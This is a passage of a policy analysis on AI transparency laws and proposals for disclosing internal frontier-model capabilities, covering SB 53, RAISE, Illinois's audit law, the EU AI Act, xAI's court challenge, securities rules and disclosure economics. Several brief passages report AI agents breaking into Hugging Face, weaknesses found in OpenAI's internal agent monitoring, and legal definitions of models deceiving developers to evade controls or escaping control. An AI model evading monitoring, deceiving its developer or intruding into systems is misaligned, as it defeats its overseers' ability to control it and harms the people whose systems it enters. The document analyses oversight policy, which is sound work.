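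METR is the only evaluator so far with this much access. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest need its permission to publish. That tier includes SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Restrictions are easier to justify on this subject, since a careless sentence about a weapon could help an attacker. But requiring permission also lets Anthropic suppress an evaluator's conclusions, which it doesn't need to do to keep dangerous details private.

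OpenAI has said it will also let outside parties evaluate its models. In October, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research finished a three-week test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. Such access is valuable but much narrower than a permanent place inside the company.

Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators at Anthropic must be independent of the developer, so they can't, for example, own its shares or take its money. Anthropic and OpenAI still choose their own reviewers. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the examiners regulators station inside the largest banks, but banks don't choose their examiners.

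## What laws make public and what they reserve for regulators

A company that invites reviewers in can negotiate what they publish, but a law can take away some of that choice. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union each have a law that requires frontier developers to publish some information about risk and send more to officials in confidence. As of December 2026, the Californian and European laws are in force. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's main duties begin a year later.

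### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025), the text of the law, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

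The compute threshold may exclude many important models. According to IT之家, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If Anthropic counts training compute the way SB 53 does, the law required no report for those models, though Anthropic publishes system cards anyway. More models will fall below the threshold as training becomes more efficient. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definition by 1 January 2027 and every year after.

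A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, how it responds when a model crosses one, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. It must also publish a transparency report each time it deploys a new frontier model. Much of the report is basic information, such as the release date, languages and intended uses. The important part summarizes the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't require the developer to disclose its training method, compute or weights.

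SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, covering single incidents in which a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. A developer therefore has to report on whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, but not on whether it could do an accountant's job. Employers and schools that need time to prepare learn nothing from SB 53's disclosures beyond what companies already advertise.

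"Deploying" a model means making it available to outsiders for use, so a model that only employees use triggers no public report. Giving outsiders access mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment either. Anthropic probably deployed Mythos Preview when it gave its Glasswing partners access, since they used it to find flaws in their own software.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large developer sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Only staff who need the summaries may see them, and the public can't get them through a records request. The legislature may once have planned to make the assessments public. Stanford Law School's *AI Life Cycle Core Principles Framework Scoring Analysis* (2025) outlines an earlier draft that has a clause headed "Internal use assessment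 publication" where the final law has the confidential summaries. The legislature justified the secrecy by saying that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details, but a weak one for withholding the summaries in full.

Under SB 53, developers can redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full version for five years. No official has to approve the redactions, and the law doesn't automatically give anyone in government the full version. The attorney general could presumably demand it in a lawsuit.

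Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. An incident counts only if it causes death, injury or catastrophic harm, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so California could have required a report only if they deceived OpenAI in that way.

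SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer makes them in good faith and on reasonable grounds. The ban covers voluntary statements as well as the required reports. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. No such suit appears to have become public in the law's first year.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy most of California's definitions and duties, including reports at release and confidential summaries of internal risk. DLA Piper (2026) describes the three laws as an emerging de facto national standard.

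New York is stricter about timing. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires the state's agreement for any schedule of internal summaries other than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and name their main owners.

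According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the first version of New York's RAISE Act included audits and let the attorney general see a developer's unredacted safety protocol. The final version has neither, but it allows the new office to consider additional reporting or publication requirements. New York could therefore become the first of the three states to demand more public information about internal models without passing another law.

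Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer, from 2028, to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the law's transparency requirements. The auditor and the developer can't have a financial interest in each other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read the unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. To protect its secrets, the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no notes.

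The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer complied, what it did wrong and how well its internal controls work. Within 30 days the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. State officials get the redacted copy too, so in Illinois a private auditor normally sees more than the government does.

In an Illinois audit, unlike in METR's review of Anthropic, the auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures. If a company promises to test each model's hacking ability before release but runs a test that is far too easy, an auditor could find that it kept its promise without discovering how well the model can hack.

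### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching that level or of learning that it will.

European law requires developers to document a model's architecture, size, training process, data and compute, and to give this documentation to the Commission's AI Office on request. If the documents aren't enough, the AI Office can test the model. Officials may ask only for what they need and are legally required to protect trade secrets.

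The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out a voluntary way to comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Signatories send the AI Office a full report on each new model with systemic risk around the time they put it on the market. The report explains in broad terms how they built the model, and it covers what the model can do and why they consider the risks acceptable. It also includes at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, which makes it harder to show officials only flattering results. Signatories can't redact the AI Office's copy unless national security law requires it.

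The public gets only a summary, and only when publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The developer can remove commercially sensitive information from it. The EU AI Act itself requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of the content it used for training, but public information about capabilities depends mostly on a voluntary code.

It is unclear whether the EU's AI Act covers models used only inside a company. The Act's recitals exclude a model used purely for internal processes, provided those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A company might argue that a model helping its researchers qualifies for this exclusion, but a regulator might answer that the research is essential to the company's next product.

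### What no law makes public

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute covered | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^25 operations |
| Public risk summary | At release | At release | At release | Around release, if necessary |
| Officials only | Internal-use summaries, incidents | Internal-use summaries, incidents | Internal-use summaries, incidents | Full model report, training details, incidents |
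| Officials automatically get the unredacted report | No | No | No | Yes, under the Code |
| Usual deadline for incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Yearly compliance audit | No | No | From 2028 | No |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher |

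None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public what a model can do before outsiders can use it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, uses it for its own research, and releases it in December. California receives up to three confidential summaries by October, but these may reveal little about capability because they only have to cover the company's assessments of risk. The public gets its first report in December, or no report if the company never releases the model. Several proposals would therefore change what triggers a report.

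The fines also differ greatly. For a company with annual worldwide revenue of €50 billion, 3% is €1.5 billion, while California's maximum equals about ten minutes of revenue. The AI Office has had the power to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but does not appear to have announced any fines.

The United States has no comparable federal law. All three state laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal rule once the state has approved it, though Illinois would approve only a rule that also required audits. In September 2026 the White House and leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord, which Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, described as an agreement to establish standards and best practices. An executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy,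 but SB 53 was still in force a year later.

### Trade secrets and compelled speech

A U.S. law requiring more disclosure would face two constitutional limits. Trade secrets are property, so the Fifth Amendment may require a government that destroys one to compensate its owner. The First Amendment restricts laws that force people, including companies, to speak.

Information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), a chemical company objected to the federal government using and disclosing its pesticide test data. The Supreme Court held that the company could have a claim for data it had submitted when the law promised confidentiality, but not for data it had submitted knowing that the law allowed disclosure. The ruling helps a state that announces its disclosure rules before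 companies submit data. But in 2002 a federal appeals court blocked a Massachusetts law that would have led to the publication of tobacco companies' ingredients, even though those companies also knew the rules.

A released model's test scores are not really secret, since anyone can test the model. An internal model's scores could qualify as trade secrets, because the company hides them and a competitor would pay to know them. States avoid making companies publish such secrets by collecting information in confidence and allowing redactions, but as a result the public learns little.

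Whether a law survives a First Amendment challenge can depend on how strictly a court examines it, according to Lawfare. Under strict scrutiny, the state must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and most laws fail. For commercial speech, courts usually apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires a substantial interest and a law that reasonably fits it. Courts are most lenient when a law requires a business to state uncontroversial facts about what it sells.

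A requirement to publish scores on named tests would be easier to defend in court than a requirement to publish risk assessments, because a score is a fact, while a company's conclusion that its model poses a low risk is partly an opinion. In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, blocked parts of a state law that made social media companies report how they defined and policed hate speech and similar content. The court thought those provisions forced the companies to express opinions on controversial subjects. An AI developer could challenge a requirement to publish risk assessments on the same grounds.

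### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

The main court case on AI disclosure concerns training data. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI that Californians can use to publish a high-level summary of their training datasets. The law lists twelve subjects for the summary, including whether the developer used synthetic data (data generated by another program).

xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* lists its claims: the law compels speech, takes its trade secrets without payment, and is too vague to follow. xAI's complaint about trade secrets isn't frivolous, since data may be the most valuable part of a training method. But a high-level summary need not reveal how a company chose, cleaned or mixed its data. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply.

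On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend California's AI training data law while xAI's challenge to it continues. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, he accepted that datasets could in theory be trade secrets, but found that xAI hadn't identified its own secrets precisely enough. For example, it hadn't claimed that its datasets were larger or smaller than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A company can usually file such details under seal, so it can prove that it has a secret without publishing it.

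The judge treated the required summary as commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny instead of the strict scrutiny xAI wanted. He explained that the information helps people decide whether to use xAI's model, or rely on its output, rather than another model (quoted in Reason, 2026). He decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, so AI Law Wiki overstates the decision when it calls it the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law.

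xAI appealed. In Knight First Amendment Institute's *Public needs greater transparency into how generative AI systems are built*, a free-speech organisation that often opposes government restrictions on speech took California's side and argued that governments should have substantial room to require accurate information about commercial products. The Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and mentioned their court's recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. They had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, so the March ruling is the latest.

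If California can require a summary of training data, it can probably require basic test results for models on sale, since those results usually reveal less about method. Judge Bernal's reasoning offers less support for disclosure rules on internal models. Nobody outside the company can choose whether to use these models, so a state would have to justify making companies publish their abilities on grounds of public safety, not customers' need for information. A court might then apply a stricter legal standard. Requiring confidential reports to a regulator is legally safer because the company doesn't have to say anything to the public.

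### Securities rules and voluntary disclosure

Companies willing to disclose more can also face legal risks, particularly while selling shares. Mowshowitz suggested that American securities law might explain why Anthropic had not yet answered OpenAI's log-perplexity post. He believed that Anthropic was in a "quiet period" until 14 December and could also face lawsuits under Section 11 of the Securities Act.

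Securities law is meant to make investors rely on a company's prospectus rather than its publicity. Before a company files a registration statement for its first public offering, it generally can't offer shares to the public. After filing, it can make written offers only through documents that meet the rules for a prospectus, and it can't complete sales until the statement takes effect. Regulators interpret "offer" broadly, so an enthusiastic post about the company's technology could count as one. Anthropic (2026) announced its filing on 26 October in a few sentences and included a paragraph stating that the announcement was not an offer to sell shares.

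Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, according to Khaleej Times' *Like SpaceX, Anthropic ran an unusual IPO process, chafing some bankers* (2026). For 25 days after a new listing of this kind, dealers generally have to make the prospectus available to buyers, and companies customarily say little. That period ends on 14 December, as Mowshowitz said. But no rule bans a company from publishing facts during this time, and the regulations protect ordinary business information of the sort it has regularly released before. A new system card would be easier to defend on that basis than Anthropic's first log-perplexity curve.

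Section 11 lets investors sue if the registration statement was false about something important, or left out something that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Investors don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. The section applies to the statement as it stood when it took effect, so a later blog post can't violate it, but a post can give investors evidence. Suppose a company's registration statement describes rapid technical progress, and three weeks later the company publishes a curve showing that progress had stopped before the offering. Investors who had lost money would ask why the statement hadn't mentioned it. Anthropic's shares rose 17% on the first day of trading and fell 8.5% on the second, so some of its new shareholders could have had losses almost immediately.

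This gives a company a reason to avoid publishing bad news soon after an offering, but also a reason to include it in the registration statement. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic's filing lists AI systems acting on their own among the risks to investors. But such filings cover what matters to shareholders, and a model's ability to help design a virus may affect the public far more than the company's profits.

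Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's curve on 4 December, so the strong version of Mowshowitz's suggestion, that Anthropic couldn't publish its figures until the period ended on 14 December, was wrong. Sam McCandlish had also responded publicly to METR's findings on 5 November, after Anthropic filed its registration statement and before it sold any shares. OpenAI was preparing its own offering. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that both companies submitted confidential paperwork while publishing warnings about AI. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI published its log-perplexity figures in November.

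A weaker version is plausible. Lawyers may have delayed Kaplan's post or removed things from it without outsiders knowing. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's registration statement says its call to slow down AI "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". Anthropic evidently thought investors might read its chief executive's essay about safety as a statement of the company's plans. This kind of caution doesn't end on 14 December, because investors can sue a listed company over any statement that deliberately or recklessly misleads them about something important.

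But securities law doesn't seem to be the main reason for Anthropic's secrecy. Ten days after the share filing, McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report on grounds of competition and safety.

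## Proposals on the timing, detail and attribution of disclosures

A company that decides for itself what to publish has to consider its trade secrets and how customers, investors and competitors will react. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers know how their models did on internal tests and policymakers often don't. It says companies can have legitimate reasons to withhold facts about training data, such as competition and security, but secrecy can also hide bad practices. Outsiders usually can't tell which is happening. Several proposals would settle in advance when a company discloses a capability, in how much detail, and whether under its own name.

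### Why companies disclose selectively

In theory, companies will publish everything voluntarily if publishing is free and buyers can verify what they read. Dranove and Jin (2010) explain this argument, which economists call unravelling, in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*. The company with the best product publishes proof of its quality to distinguish itself. Buyers then think less of the companies that said nothing, so the second-best company also gains by publishing, and so on. Eventually, buyers take silence as a sign of the worst quality.

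Suppose the quality of companies' models is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and buyers pay what they believe a model is worth. If no company publishes its model's quality, every model sells for the average, 0.5, so every company with a model above 0.5 would do better to publish. The remaining models are then worth 0.25 on average, so companies with models above 0.25 publish too. This continues until practically every company has published.

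Now suppose that publishing costs a company 0.2, because it helps competitors. Let T be the quality at which a company is indifferent between publishing and silence. If it publishes, it gets T − 0.2. If it stays silent, it gets the average quality of all the silent companies, which is T/2. So

T − 0.2 = T/2, which gives T = 0.4.

Every company below 0.4 stays silent. A company at 0.3, for example, would get 0.1 by publishing but gets 0.2 by saying nothing. Smith derives the general condition in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. When quality is spread evenly, the threshold is twice the cost, so nobody publishes at a cost of 0.5.

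In this example the strongest companies still publish. That depends on the cost being the same for every company, an assumption that Smith notes is often criticized. In AI, the most surprising results help competitors most. Suppose publishing is free for models below 0.9 but costs 0.7 for a breakthrough above 0.9. Companies with breakthroughs now stay silent, and so do those below about 0.35. The silent companies are worth about 0.35 on average, while a company at 0.95 would get only 0.25 by publishing. About a fifth of the silent companies have a breakthrough, and buyers can't tell which ones, though these are the companies the public most needs to hear from.

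Unravelling also fails when buyers aren't sure that a company has anything to disclose. If they think there is a 50% chance that it never ran the test, companies scoring below about 0.41 stay silent even when publishing is free, because buyers may mistake them for companies that didn't test. Market pressure is even weaker for an internal model, which has no customers to draw conclusions from silence. In addition, not everyone wants a model to be better at breaking into networks, a skill that may please investors but alarm regulators.

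None of this proves that governments should compel disclosure. Dranove and Jin cite a 1982 result by the economist Boyan Jovanovic that if companies stay silent only because disclosure is costly, forcing them to disclose does more harm than good. In the example, a company at 0.3 would have to spend 0.2 so that buyers could pay a more accurate price. But the model leaves out others who could benefit from disclosure, such as a hospital that would use the information to protect its computers. It also treats the cost as a pure loss, although much of it may be a gain to competitors. That gain would count in favour of disclosure in most industries, but people disagree about whether helping AI competitors move faster is a benefit.

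### Announcements that don't name the company

Ball and Kokotajlo propose in TIME that when a developer first observes a novel and major capability in a model, as defined by the developer's own safety plan, the public should hear that the model has reached it, but not how. The federal AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, could make the announcement and keep the company anonymous.

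Anonymity is hard to preserve when few companies could have made the disclosure, and it is weakest against competitors, which can rule themselves out. If four companies seem equally likely, a member of the public has a one in four chance of guessing correctly, while each of the other three companies has a one in three chance. With only two candidates, the other company would know immediately.

Later events can give outsiders more evidence about which company has the new capability. A month after the announcement, one of the four might invite a few partners to try an unreleased security tool. If a company with the capability is six times as likely to do that as a company without it, an outsider's confidence that this company has it rises from 25% to 67%. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) adds that readers may recognise a developer by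 the tests it ran. The paper proposes removing developers' names only from reports to other developers and outside experts, and letting trustworthy government bodies see the names.

Leaving a company's name out of an announcement about its model's capabilities does little to slow competitors, who still learn that the capability is possible. It does more to protect the company's reputation, which may make the company more willing to report an alarming result. But the public can't question an unnamed company or check whether it kept its safety promises, and suspicion also falls on other companies. An agency could reduce these problems by withholding the name for only a fixed period, such as three months.

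The trigger for disclosure is a bigger weakness. Each company writes its own safety plan, so one may announce a result that another considers routine, and each has a reason to set its thresholds high. The agency would also need a legal deadline for publishing. Kokotajlo himself later argued that officials who know a company's secret may prefer to keep it.

### When a report should be due

Most rules tie the public report to a model's release. Companies already run tests and write system cards at that point, so adding requirements is easy. But staff are also under the most pressure to finish quickly then, and if a report can hold up a launch, they will sacrifice quality to finish it on time. By release, the model has often spent weeks or months inside the company, where somebody could have stolen or misused it. Tying reports to release also implies that an unreleased model is harmless, and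 gives a company that dislikes reporting another reason not to release a model.

*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes earlier reporting, whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. In the report, the developer would argue that this use is safe. Internal use can begin well before a model is announced. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the official announcement.

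Moving the trigger to internal use doesn't remove the rush, though, since researchers who want a better model will be just as impatient as customers. It can also be hard to say when internal use begins, because companies keep training and updating their models. Companies would probably resist a duty to publish immediately about unannounced models more strongly than any other disclosure duty.

Reporting on a fixed schedule avoids some of these difficulties. A company could report every quarter on all its important models, whether or not it had released any. To limit the burden, a rule might cover an unreleased model only if it is much more capable than the public ones and employees have used it for some minimum period. Some models would still be in use before a report covered them. Readers would have to treat the last model's results as evidence about the next, which is reasonable if progress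 is gradual and the company's safeguards are strong enough for the models it may train in the next six months. Reports have to become more frequent when progress speeds up. If METR is right that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, a quarterly report from Anthropic covers as much progress as a half-yearly one used to.

A rule could also let companies delay publication by a few months. They would have more time to decide what to include and would be less likely to reveal a product before its launch. In *Verrecchia (1983)*, lecture slides on one of the papers that introduced disclosure costs, Zhu notes that the competitive cost may fall over time and lead more companies to disclose. If it fell from 0.2 to 0.05 in the earlier example, only companies below 0.1 would stay silent, instead of those below 0.4.

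However, warnings lose value during a delay. Sixteen days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, OpenAI released a model that matched it on a hacking test. If Anthropic had waited three months, defenders would have received the warning more than two months after a comparable model went on sale. A delay makes more sense for information that competitors want now and the public can still use later, such as how a company divides its computing power.

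### What each audience receives

In their paper on internal models, Charnock and colleagues propose what a company's reports should contain. Reports would cover any model that does important work inside the company, such as writing training code or generating training data, even if customers can use it too, so releasing a model wouldn't end the company's duty to report on it. The company would report whenever its use of internal models changed significantly, and at least every 90 days.

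Charnock and colleagues prefer a separate, regular report to a section in a system card, which would tend to cover only the work that went into the model being released. Their split between public summaries and confidential details would look like this for some of the main items:

| Subject | Public version | Confidential version |
|---|---|---|
| Relation to released models | After a short delay | At once |
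| Computing power used by internal models | Summary or rescaled figures | Amounts, such as hours of chip time |
| Uses | General list, such as coding | Specific steps in training, and how independently models work |
| Safeguards | General description | Monitoring systems and sensitive test results |
| Who has access | Summary | Which employees |

The proposals treat disclosures about computing power with particular care. If competitors learn that a company has suddenly moved much of its computing power to internal models, they may conclude that it is automating its research and rush to do the same. A company could say that the share of computing power it devotes to internal models has risen by 40% since January without revealing the share itself.

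The extra work should be modest for companies that already write confidential summaries for California, since they could redact and publish these. But the company decides which changes are "significant". Charnock and colleagues mention that Delaney and colleagues would address this by requiring a new report whenever something invalidates the company's previous argument for safety, with longer reports for larger increases in risk. A company whose risks had barely changed could mostly reaffirm its last report.

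Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders would struggle to verify these disclosures, but argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. The record deters lies only if somebody eventually finds out the truth, which is less likely for a model that is never released outside the company.

Kolt and colleagues propose varying the detail by recipient. Government bodies would receive nearly everything, including the architecture, data, compute and training techniques of current and upcoming models. Other developers and independent experts would receive test results, incident reports, evidence of dangerous capabilities and descriptions of safeguards. An incident report to a competitor would describe what happened but leave out the model's architecture, training method, compute and data. Only developers that contribute reports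 would receive them, so no company could learn from the others while hiding its own results. Companies might also pay a deposit when they join and get it back gradually for taking part in good faith.

There is good reason to tell competitors, since they are likely to have the same capability next. A company that learns how a rival's model managed to write malicious software can look for the same behaviour in its own. But competitors would learn more from the full results of a hacking test than from a public announcement, and the public would not receive those results. It may be relevant that three of the paper's ten authors did the work at Google DeepMind, whose parent company would be one of the recipients.

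Kolt and colleagues also admit that information about development overlaps with information about risk. In their biosecurity example, tests of a model's general skill in biology go only to governments, while tests of its dangerous biological abilities also go to other developers and experts. A test of whether a model can design a laboratory experiment could belong in either group.

### Figures for the whole industry

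An agency that collected reports from every developer could choose to publish only industry-wide figures, such as the best internal model's score on a hacking test. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered internal models at four companies, is the closest example so far.

Averages do little to hide individual scores when few companies contribute. Suppose four companies' best models score 50, 55, 60 and 75, and the agency publishes the average, 60. The company that scored 50 can work out that the other three average about 63. If the models that scored 55 and 60 are on sale, that company can test them and calculate that the last company's secret model scored 75.

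Disclosing a range is safer than disclosing an exact score. The agency could say that at least one internal model scores above 70. The public would then know how far the technology has got, while competitors would still learn that such a score is possible, but not exactly how high it was. The industry's best result may be all that an exam board or an employer needs to plan ahead, but nobody could use it to hold a particular company responsible.

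### A model that crosses a threshold in March

Suppose one of four leading companies tests a new model on 10 March and finds that it has crossed the company's threshold for dangerous hacking ability. Employees start using it the same day, and the company releases it on 10 September. In the table below, quarterly reports are assumed to appear on the last day of the quarter. Kolt and colleagues do not specify when companies should report, so the company is assumed to report promptly under their scheme.

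| Scheme | What the public learns | What officials learn | What competitors learn beyond that |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report at release, as in current state laws | September: risk summary from a named company | Within about three months: confidential summary of internal risks | Nothing |
| Ball and Kokotajlo, with anonymity | March: some company has crossed a hacking threshold | March: which company | Nothing |
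| Quarterly report, no delay | 31 March: what the company's internal model can do | The same | Nothing |
| Quarterly report, three-month delay | 30 June: what the model could do in March | The same | Nothing |
| Charnock and colleagues | March: a named company's internal models are now much better at hacking | March: details of uses and safeguards | Nothing |
| Kolt and colleagues | Nothing before release | March: test results and training details | March: test results and safeguards, perhaps without the name |
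| Quarterly industry-wide figures | 31 March: range of the industry's best score | 31 March: each company's score | Nothing |

Small exemptions can delay a scheduled disclosure until after the model is released. Suppose a quarterly rule covers an unreleased model only after 60 days of internal use, and lets the company publish each report up to three months after the quarter ends. If a model qualifies on 9 May, it belongs in the second-quarter report, which the company can publish as late as 30 September, when the model in this example has already been on sale for 20 days.

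A warning in March would also help some people more than others. A hospital could test its backups and install security updates faster. Maintainers of widely used software need to know which flaws the model has found, and none of these schemes is designed to provide that information. The company would have to tell them separately, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing.

The best parts of these proposals can be combined. For example, in March the agency could announce that a company's model had crossed a hacking threshold, while officials received the details and maintainers learned about the flaws. In June the company could publish a summary under its own name. The public and competitors would not learn at any stage how the company trained the model.

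Competitors would still learn six months before the release that such a model was possible. This would hardly help them if they were only weeks behind. It could help a lot if they were a year behind, but secrecy is also most dangerous then, when one company has a capability that nobody else can match. The early announcement seems to do more good than harm in both cases, though less clearly in the second.

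All these dates depend on the company having tested its model on 10 March. If it had waited until August, it would have had no crossing to announce before then, and the public would have had at most a month's warning. Dranove and Jin describe the same problem with medicines, where a company that must publish everything it finds about side effects may study them less. Charnock and colleagues' fixed benchmarks help because the company must report its scores even if it suspects nothing, but neither of the two benchmarks they suggest tests hacking. A disclosure rule therefore needs to specify which tests a company must run and how soon after training. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* observes that regulators can't reliably find out which internal systems exist, so somebody must also be able to inspect the company.
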